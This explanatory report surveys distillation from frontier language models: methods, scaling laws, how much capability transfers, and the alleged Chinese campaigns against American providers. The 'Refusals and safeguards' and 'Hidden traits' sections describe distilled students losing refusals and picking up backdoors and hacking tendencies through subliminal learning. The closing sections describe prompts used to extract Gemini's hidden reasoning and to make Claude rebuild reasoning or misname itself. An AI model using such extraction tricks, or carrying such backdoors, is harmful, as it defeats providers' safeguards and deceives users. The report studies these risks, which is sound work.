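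The grader can work from a rubric, a list of specific, weighted criteria. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rubric-based method that needs only text from the teacher. For each problem, the teacher writes four answers, compares them with eight attempts by the student, and writes criteria that target what the student is missing. The teacher then marks each attempt against every criterion without seeing its own answers again.

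With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, reached through OpenAI's API, a 4-billion-parameter student went from 24.2% to 65.0% on AIME 2024. Simpler methods that gave each attempt a single score or preference did nearly as well, the best of them reaching 62.5%. The researchers also ran a comparison with an open-weight teacher, where they could use its probabilities too:

| Training method | Access to the teacher | Average on four mathematics contests |
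|---|---|---|
| None (student at the start) | – | 15.6 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | Text | 17.3 |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities | 32.8 |
| Rubric grading | Text | 45.9 |
| (The teacher itself) | – | 56.5 |

Grading probably worked better because probability is a poor guide to correctness. When one attempt was right and the other wrong, the rubric scored the right one higher about 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities favoured it only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the teacher assigns higher probability to fluent but flawed reasoning than to correct work in an unfamiliar style. However, the student was very small, and software could have marked these contest problems instead.

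Analysts disagree about how much grading matters. CNAS counts it as one of four main channels of unauthorised distillation, alongside synthetic data, reasoning traces and data cleaning. The analyst Ben Thompson has claimed that Chinese companies distil during RL. Lambert replies that this can't improve a model much, because graders in RL are messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use that way. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek used Claude this way, but Lambert considers the number of samples very small, enough for a small experiment or to get an internal model started. Lambert thinks distillation matters mostly in SFT, and matters less overall as companies do more RL.

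The cost argument depends heavily on the task. Lambert says in a lecture that feedback from a model such as GPT-4o costs under a cent per prompt, while human feedback costs $1 to $10 or more. At a cent each, grading all five million attempts in DeepSeek's RL run on its 32-billion-parameter model would have cost about $50,000, which is not prohibitive. But that price is for an older model reading something short. CNAS distinguishes problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve from those that take 10 million, and a grader would have to read a thousand times as much text for the longer ones. Lambert's objection is therefore strongest for long tasks, which are also the ones that most need a strong grader.

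A developer might get around the cost by buying a few thousand verdicts from the stronger model and training its own grader on them. In that case, a small number of samples would not show that the effect was minor. But the grader would inherit any faults in those verdicts, and Lambert notes that models are inconsistent judges and tend to favour their own writing. Nobody has published a test of this on a large model. CNAS concedes that measuring the gain from distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Text-only grading clearly can transfer skill, but present evidence gives little reason to think it has been a main source of it.

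### Writing tasks and environments

A stronger model can also write the problems. Lambert says getting good prompts is now often the hardest part of building a dataset, especially prompts with environments that RL can use later. An environment is a computer set-up in which an agent works, along with a test of whether the agent succeeded. A typical environment contains a copy of a software project with a bug that makes some tests fail. A model writes a description of the bug, and the agent has to make the tests pass.

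The choice of training tasks strongly affects how well the student performs. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, training an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 sessions from each. The students' scores ranged from 0.4% to 10.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 0% to 32% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified. The best source for SWE-bench was synthetic, a set of artificially created software faults, but the best source for Terminal-Bench was questions that people had posted on the computing forum Super User.

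Models were useful for expanding a small set of tasks. One of the best sources had only 997 different tasks, which models rewrote into over 21,000 versions. This rewriting kept scores rising in the largest runs, but it had made no reliable difference with only 10,000 examples.

A frontier model can help even if the student never trains on its output. Raoof and colleagues gave candidate tasks to GPT-5 and selected them by response length alone, keeping those that drew the longest responses on the theory that they were harder. Students trained on these tasks averaged 17.4 on three benchmarks, compared with 14.1 for students trained on randomly chosen tasks.

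### Recorded agent sessions

Recording a teacher's agent sessions requires only an ordinary text API. The developer supplies the tools and runs the commands on its own computers, and the teacher reads the results and writes the next command.

*Fisher-R1* (2026) did this with a closed model to train an agent for statistical analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through 4,611 problems, exploring the data, checking assumptions and choosing a test. The researchers had invented the problems, so they knew the right conclusions. They dropped any session that reached a wrong conclusion or reported a p-value off by more than a factor of ten, and used the remaining 3,851 as the starting point for further training.

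Training on agent sessions takes more care than training on plain answers. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and web research, found that results got substantially worse when the recorded tool commands used a different format from the one the student would use. Training on agent sessions alone also made the student a worse agent, because it lost some of its ability to follow instructions and reason step by step. Mixing in general examples throughout training fixed this.

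Recorded sessions, like other traces, have the weakness that they don't include the student's own errors. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) addresses this using text alone. The student starts the task, and the teacher takes over partway through and finishes it. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter student produced a list of files that violated the task's requirements. The teacher, GLM-4.6, identified the problem in the output, corrected the command and checked the result. The student trained only on the teacher's three turns, with its own mistake as context. The teacher also writes far less text than if it did every task from the beginning.

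### Cleaning training data

A model can read a dataset and mark what to throw out. CNAS includes in this use everything from removing junk before pre-training to spotting subtle reasoning errors in SFT examples. The developer sends the model documents or examples and gets back a label or score for each.

Pre-training datasets can run to trillions of tokens, far too many to pay a frontier model to read. A developer could instead have the model label a sample and train a small classifier on those labels to do the rest, which makes the frontier model less essential. SFT datasets are small enough to check in full, but GPT verification brought no benefit in the OpenThoughts experiments. Of the four channels on CNAS's list, this one has the least published evidence.

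### Written procedures without any training

A stronger model can transfer some skill to a student without changing the student. Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026), in *Artifact Distillation*, had Claude Opus 4.5 solve practice problems and write plain-language notes on the methods it had used. If it got a problem wrong, it saw the correct answer and wrote new notes. Each note has a line on when it applies. The student reads those lines, picks the notes that look useful, and answers the question with those notes in its context.

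On 119 test problems, the notes raised the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, from 0.580 to 0.651. On spatial reasoning, Haiku improved from 0.587 to 0.707, beating the 0.647 that the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored without notes, at 60% of the cost. On matching columns between tables, Haiku improved from 0.498 to 0.675. It gained nothing on word puzzles or contest mathematics, although Opus had its largest lead in mathematics.

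Ozdayi and Wadhwa conclude that a note helps if it applies to many problems and supplies a step the student would otherwise skip. The spatial notes, for instance, doubled the share of answers in which Haiku traced the boundary of each region. The mathematics notes were mostly too specialised, and Haiku chose none of them in 75% of cases. Removing duplicates from the notes nearly halved Haiku's overall gain, perhaps because a weaker model benefits from repetition and worked examples.

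The same notes raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from another company, Alibaba, from 0.730 to 0.800. Almost all the gain came from table matching, which rose from 0.408 to 0.671, while scores on the other three tasks changed by about 0.02 or less. The experiment covered only short, single-answer problems. Such notes might be more useful to an agent on a long task, but that is untested.

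### What access each method needs

| Method | Minimum access to the teacher |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers or reasoning traces | Text, including the trace if the student is to learn the reasoning |
| On-policy distillation, one token at a time | Probabilities for text the student wrote, and normally a shared tokenizer |
| On-policy distillation, full distribution | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which in practice means the weights |
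| Multi-teacher distillation | Weights, since each specialist starts as a copy of the student |
| Self-distillation with hints | Text, if an outside model writes the hints |
| Grading, with or without a rubric | Text |
| Writing or selecting tasks | Text, or only the length of the answers |
| Recorded agent sessions | Text, including tool commands |
| Cleaning data | Text |
| Written procedures | Text |

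API customers generally get only text, so a developer who wants to train on a teacher's probabilities has to use its own models or someone else's open-weight ones. Lambert says developers also turned to open models more often once closed APIs stopped returning full reasoning traces.

A developer has to run an open-weight teacher on its own hardware, which is a drawback in a state short of chips. A closed model is still useful for most of the methods in the table. If rubric grading works as well on large students as it did on a small one, a developer who can get only text from a frontier model may be at little disadvantage.

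## How much capability transfers in controlled tests

Student models differ greatly in how much they can learn from the same teacher's text. When DeepSeek trained six students on the same R1 examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 and 28 points lower on GPQA Diamond. Size explains part of that gap, but the quality of the base model seems to matter at least as much.

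### Student size and the base model

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* allows a cleaner comparison. Eleven teachers each solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained five base models on each teacher's traces. These are the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks for three of the teachers:

| Student | Taught by R1 | Taught by QwQ-32B | Taught by GPT-OSS-120B |
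|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6 | 33.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 | 52.0 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 27.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.8 | 61.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.1 | 77.4 | 66.7 |
| (The teacher itself) | 91.1 | 85.2 | 88.3 |

Within a model family, the larger student always did much better. But Qwen3-4B scored two to three times as high as Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice its size. Pre-training is a likely reason. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (Wani, Page et al., 2026) puts the pre-training data at 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3-8B and 15.6 trillion for the Llama 3 models. Similarly, in *Compress-Distill* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student reached 86.6% accuracy, while a 20-billion-parameter student reached only 81.5%. Dependence on pre-training would be a problem for a capped state, because pre-training is what a cap restricts most directly.

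Small students can also stop learning much from a given kind of data. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B improved from 71.8% to 79.7% as its training set grew from 16,500 to 88,900 examples, but the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. For another student, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with the newer V4-Flash as the teacher made almost no difference (81.0% against 80.6%). The point where gains level off depends on the test, though, and the OpenThoughts students were still improving on harder contest problems at around a million examples.

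### A scaling law and the capacity gap

Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to students that learned to match a teacher's probabilities during pre-training. It predicts the student's loss, $L_S$, which measures how badly the student predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

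Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on $D_S$ tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants. The teacher's size and training data don't appear because they affect the student's loss only through $L_T$.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer, so an enormous student with unlimited data would match the teacher's loss. The rest of the second term represents how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it grows as the teacher improves. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. At first this improves the student overall, but beyond some point the second term rises faster than the first falls, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call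 this the capacity gap.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the best teacher is about two and a half times as large as the student. Busbridge and colleagues concluded that this size rule is only a special case, and that the best choice of teacher depends on how well each model can learn. The formula expresses this through the ratio of $L_T$ to $\tilde{L}_S$. A student with more parameters or more training can use a better teacher. The formula fitted their measurements to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

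As Song and Zheng point out, these laws describe pre-training on general text, and it isn't obvious that they apply to fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. But *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found a similar effect in fine-tuning. Small students often learned less from large teachers or long reasoning traces than from simpler material, and the problem was worse for base models than for instruction-tuned models.

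Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated those experiments in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and also compared the results with the student's score before distillation, which the earlier work had not done. In most cases, training on the teacher's mathematics solutions had made the student worse, so the earlier work had largely measured how much harm different teachers did. The students were Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already post-trained, and the extra training may have damaged their existing skills.

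Kajitsuka and colleagues then tested distillation on 15 sets of reasoning puzzles, chosen because the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. This time, distillation helped in most cases. When they compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, they saw signs of a capacity gap on 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation worked consistently. They saw such signs on only 2 of 10 tasks when comparing a teacher that wrote short answers with one that wrote long traces.

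When one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it solved more of the problems and therefore supplied more correct examples. So although the capacity gap is real, it gives a developer little reason to avoid a far stronger teacher.

How well a trace suits a student can also be partly measured before training. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* introduces a ratio that does this. For each token in a trace, the researchers recorded its rank among the student's predictions (1 for the most likely) and its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave it. They then divided the total rank by the total surprisal. A trace with a low ratio is unfamiliar to the student but not too far from its own predictions, because it contains tokens that the student finds improbable but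 still ranks near the top. The ratio correlated strongly with how well students did after training, at 0.86 on average.

### Epoch AI's estimate of the compute saved

A benchmark score doesn't show how much of a larger training run distillation can replace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to estimate this in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), using Qwen models distilled from R1. By its estimate, a distilled model needs several times less pre-training computation to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH.

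Epoch AI took the size of this discrepancy as a warning against relying on particular benchmarks. The likely explanation is that a student can solve many contest problems by working carefully from school mathematics, while a question about quantum mechanics or organic chemistry requires facts. The traces demonstrate that kind of working at length, but the facts come mostly from pre-training. The smallest student scored only 10 points lower than the 32-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, but 28 points lower on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's data also contained far more mathematics than science.

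A rough check using figures from Wani and colleagues fits a several-fold saving in computation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.4 on GPQA Diamond before distillation and 49 after training on R1's examples. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored 46.7, and its training took almost nine times as much computation as the 8B model's training and distillation combined. But the 70B model wasn't trained to write long reasoning traces, so some of the distilled model's advantage comes from reasoning at length, which a developer could also get from its own RL. Wani and colleagues report a saving of more than 2,000-fold from distillation, but that figure leaves out the pre-training of the student's base model.

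For broad ability, Epoch AI relied on weaker evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the data saved by distillation, which was only part of the pipeline. OpenAI's "mini" models, judging by their speed, may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. They are only slightly worse on many tests, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These savings are in data and parameters, and neither is easy to convert into savings in computation.

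Epoch AI estimated a several-fold gain for a model that keeps about 95% of the original's performance across many fields. It guessed that this would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it, and said it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities. DeepSeek trained the R1 students on text, not on token probabilities as Epoch AI wrote in a note to its essay. The estimate is therefore more relevant to API customers than the note suggests, provided they can get full reasoning traces.

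This is probably the best available estimate, but it is a judgement based on a handful of models. The gain was measured in early 2026 on students of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and it might be quite different for a student with hundreds of billions.

### Training on traces from three commercial models

Most controlled tests use open-weight teachers. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about defences, also tested what a small student could learn from closed teachers. Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then compared with the base model without fine-tuning and with a student that saw only questions and final answers. GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems, and MATH of much harder contest problems.

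| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview traces | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 traces | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini traces | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The GSM8K gain is very large partly because the base model started at under 1%, which is suspiciously low for such easy problems. The base model probably failed largely because it didn't give answers in the form the test required. Training on bare answers would fix the form but also train the model to answer immediately, without working through the problem. The traces showed it how to work through a problem, and it may already have been able to do most of the arithmetic.

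On MATH, training on the traces added only 1 to 5 points over training on questions and answers. The choice of teacher also made little difference. In the paper's main experiments, the same student scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH after learning from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, which is open-weight. With a 3-billion-parameter student and a few thousand problems, access to a commercial frontier model gave no additional benefit. A larger student might gain more from the better teachers, but this experiment can't show that.

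### Narrow skills and broad ones

Small students do best on narrow tasks. *MetroLLM-Bench* (Hendriks, 2026) tested models as the software behind a ticket machine in six metro systems, where they had to plan routes, calculate fares and handle disruptions. A student with 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 examples, scored 91.3 on the part of the test that software can mark. This was about the same as GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort (91.4) and slightly above two versions of GPT-5.6 (90.6 and 90.0).

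Distillation explains only part of the result. The student had scored about 89 before any training, and a set of hand-written rules with no language model reached 84.6. The teachers were open Qwen models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, so the student matched a frontier model without learning from one. Stronger students also benefited less from distillation. Training on the teachers' examples added 7 points for a student with 2 billion parameters and 2 points for the one with 4 billion, and it slightly lowered the score of a student with 27 billion.

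The ticket machine also avoids the usual weakness of small models, which is remembering facts, because the prompt and the tools were meant to supply every fact the model needed, with one exception. Students fall further behind when they have to rely on memory. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse than the full ones on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge. Students may also be poor at recognising what they don't know. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) gave distilled reasoning models questions about events after their training data ended, and the models declined to answer only 8%. This roughly matches a 2023 warning by Gudibande and colleagues that imitation would teach a student to guess.

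There is less evidence on unfamiliar problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained student models on solutions from one collection of mathematics problems and tested them on five collections, including olympiad questions. Most of the students got worse overall. In Hendriks's test, many of the held-out questions shared a template with training questions, and 60% of those that could be checked had the same start and destination as at least one training question. High scores on such a test don't show that a student could handle a new kind of problem. Epoch AI raises the same concern when it says that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks.

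Long agent tasks are probably harder still to learn by imitation. The ticket machine had to finish each case within twenty rounds of tool use. The agent that Raoof and colleagues trained succeeded only about half as often on the harder command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 as on the software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, following Lambert, thinks a model typically needs its own large-scale RL to work well in many environments, which requires computers and test environments.

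### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Students trained only to copy a teacher's text usually perform worse than the teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, no student beat its teacher in any of the 55 teacher–student pairs. The closest was Qwen3-14B, which scored 68.8 after learning from Magistral Small, which scored 71.0.

Matching probabilities leaves more room. A few of Busbridge and colleagues' students did reach a lower loss than their teachers, something their formula can't represent because its second term is always positive. On-policy distillation gives clearer results. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics with RL, then used each as a teacher for models of every size. Whenever the student was larger than the teacher,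 it ended up with a higher score. They fitted the student's best accuracy, $G$, with this formula:

$$1-G = 0.97\;N_S^{-0.30}\;N_T^{\,0.27}\;(1-G_T)^{0.95}$$

$N_S$ and $N_T$ are the sizes of the student and teacher in billions of parameters, and $G_T$ is the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher is larger than the student, $N_T$ is set to the student's size. For a 14-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter teacher that gets 40% of the problems right, the formula gives an error rate of $0.97 \times 0.45 \times 0.83 \times 0.62$, or about 22%, and so an accuracy of 78%. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher in the study.

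The small teacher presumably can't do anything that the large student couldn't. RL has trained it to take the kinds of step that lead to right answers, and its scores steer the student towards those steps. A teacher of the student's own size worked better, taking the 14-billion-parameter student to 87.3%. At every size, training with a same-size teacher came within half a point of running RL on the student directly. Larger teachers helped little more, and the smallest student did worse with the 14-billion-parameter teacher (37.7%) than with the 3-billion-parameter one (40.8%).

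A developer in a capped state could use this method to reduce the compute needed for RL, by running RL on a small model and passing the result to a large one. But the method needs the teacher's probabilities, and all the models tested came from one family, so it doesn't help much with copying a closed foreign model.

RL after distillation is a more general way for a student to surpass its teacher, because it rewards solving the problem rather than imitating the teacher. The gains can be large, as they were for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. The Allen Institute trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think with RL after the model had learned mostly from traces by R1 and QwQ-32B. It at least matched R1 in contest mathematics, although R1 is about twenty times its size.

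So a student model can surpass its teacher, but only if its developer has a good base model and enough computing power for RL. A state under a training cap may lack both.

### Refusals and safeguards

A student model doesn't reliably learn its teacher's refusals of dangerous requests along with its skills, and it can lose refusals it already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes students from several model families that learned only harmless tasks from a teacher. They got better at the tasks but became more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the template used to format the training prompts made this effect worse.

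Training on the teacher's refusals doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on safe refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, and they became easier to trick into harmful answers. The paper suggests several causes. The teacher failed about 3% of the time, and distillation may have amplified its weaknesses. The refusals came without the reasoning behind them, so a student could learn the wording of a refusal without learning when to refuse. Fine-tuning may also have made the students forget some of their earlier safety training.

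*DART* (2026) reports a similar result on questions about when it is right to treat demographic groups differently. The student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe. Further training fixed this, and the final model was more accurate and less toxic than the original. Developers can apparently restore safeguards lost in distillation, but they have to do so deliberately.

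Distillation doesn't weaken every kind of good behaviour. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, distilled models protected private information better than ordinary instruction-tuned ones, leaking it in 5% of cases in one test, compared with 22%. But they agreed with stereotypes about twice as often on neutral prompts (10.5% against 4.9%), and their output was slightly more toxic. These studies mostly used small students and fine-tuning methods that need little compute, so the size of the effects could differ with larger students or other methods. Still, a developer that distils a closed model shouldn't expect to inherit its provider's safety work.

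### Hidden traits

A student can also pick up traits that are not visible in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026). They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them. A student also picked up a general tendency to behave badly from a teacher that had one.

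Cloud, Le and colleagues wrote in *Subliminal Learning*, an earlier summary of the work, that the effect occurred only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. They had a theoretical reason to expect this. If two models start from the same parameters, training one on the other's outputs tends to move it in the same direction, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

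Later work shows that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but the effect is usually small without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied how much the teacher and student had in common. When both came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students chose the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any student in a control group. For these students, the typical increase was 35 percentage points. With the same OLMo model, 86% passed that test, and the typical increase was about 10 points. When two Pythia models had different starting parameters and saw their pre-training data in a different order, only 19% passed, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. When the teacher and student came from different families,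 14% passed, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. A trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and part of that direction is specific to the model. That part affects unrelated data, but it has little effect on a model with different internals.

The first experiments used simple traits such as favourite animals, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the effect to more serious ones. Students acquired a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input), a tendency to hack in an agent task, and a better ability to count letters. The results depended heavily on the set-up, so they are evidence that such transfer can happen, but not that it is common.

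Someone who distils from a rival's closed model will normally use a different base model, which should make hidden transfer weak. But the training data will be ordinary text rather than strings of numbers, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through such text, even after filtering.

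## The alleged campaigns against American providers

American AI companies have accused Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation since January 2025, and in September 2026 three US government agencies named six of those developers. A provider can see which accounts send requests to its models and what they ask, but not what customers do with the answers. The evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs is therefore much better than the evidence that they trained on them, though accusers often conflate the two.

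### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

The earliest accusation concerned DeepSeek's R1. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, Microsoft's security researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but published none of it.

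OpenAI gave more detail on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from. It said the employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI described "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences and complained of unauthorised resellers. It linked most of the distillation it saw to China and some to Russia.

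APIs are built to receive requests from code, so that point alone is weak evidence. The routers are more suspicious, but OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, so anyone there who just wanted to use ChatGPT would also have to hide their location. The memo also came a year too late to settle whether the original R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, presents the memo as new evidence, but the new material concerns what DeepSeek did after releasing R1, so it adds little on that question.

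### Google's 100,000 prompts

On the same day as OpenAI's memo, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign against Google's Gemini models. Gemini usually shows users only a summary of its reasoning trace, and Google identified more than 100,000 prompts meant to make it reveal the full trace. One instruction told Gemini to keep the language of its "thinking content" the same as the user's. Because the questions covered many kinds of task, Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

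Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces. If so, the attempt at distillation may have produced little useful training data.

Google did not attribute the campaign to China. It blamed companies and researchers around the world for such attempts in general, and had seen no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. But Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, counted Google among three American companies that had detected distillation by Chinese firms. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the House committee on China, likewise listed Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies that had accused Chinese ones. Google's report does describe Chinese hackers who misused Gemini for other purposes, which may have caused the confusion.

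### Anthropic's account of three companies

The most detailed accusation from a provider is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | Grounds for attribution |
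|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, rewriting politically sensitive answers | Account metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product roadmap |

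Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It had also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three, for less than 1%.

DeepSeek's requests are the hardest to explain as ordinary use. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning it imagined was behind it. A developer who can't get a model's real reasoning trace can use the reconstructed reasoning as a substitute. Others asked for inoffensive ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated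 patterns, apparently to spread the load and avoid detection.

Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to see that they were connected. Later in its campaign, it focused on reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

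A single request often looked harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when it saw variations on such a prompt tens of thousands of times, across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

### From requests to training

All of this evidence concerns requests. We can only infer that the answers were used for training, and the inference is stronger for some companies than for others. An AI developer might also use Claude to help its engineers write software or to compare its own model with a rival's. MiniMax's requests were mostly about coding and tool use, which a programmer would also need from Claude. The US agencies later reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, so some of the 13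 million exchanges could have come from that work.

Anthropic says the volume, structure and focus of the requests differed from normal use. This is plausible, and the quick move to a new model is consistent with this explanation, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone, but it released only a description and one approximate prompt, without logs or a sample of the traffic. It also used the announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

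Toner, who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models to improve their own. That seems right, because three providers described similar behaviour and requests for imagined reasoning have few other obvious uses. But Toner added that public information doesn't show how much distillation has helped.

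### The US government's accusations

The government first endorsed the companies' claims. On 23 April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

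In July, Kratsios made a more specific accusation. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale, and that the administration claimed the outputs were used to train Moonshot's Kimi K3. Researchers objected within a day. According to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), they complained that nobody had produced evidence for the training claim, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3 itself.

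The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They thought the Chinese government probably knew.

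Much of the advisory lists which teacher models were allegedly used to train which student models. Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Claude Fable 5 data to train K3. Alibaba allegedly used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer-service skills, among other things. The agencies accused StepFun of distilling nine Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4, and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. They said MiniMax had used Claude and Gemini for its M2 model and had tried to trick Claude Code into identifying itself as a MiniMax product, possibly to get training examples in which the assistant already used the right name.

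A provider couldn't tell from its own traffic which Chinese model its outputs had helped to train. The agencies don't explain how they made that link. They may have had intelligence from inside the companies or matched the dates of requests to model releases. They also don't make clear how much they relied on the providers' own reports, so their agreement with Anthropic about three of the companies may not be independent confirmation.

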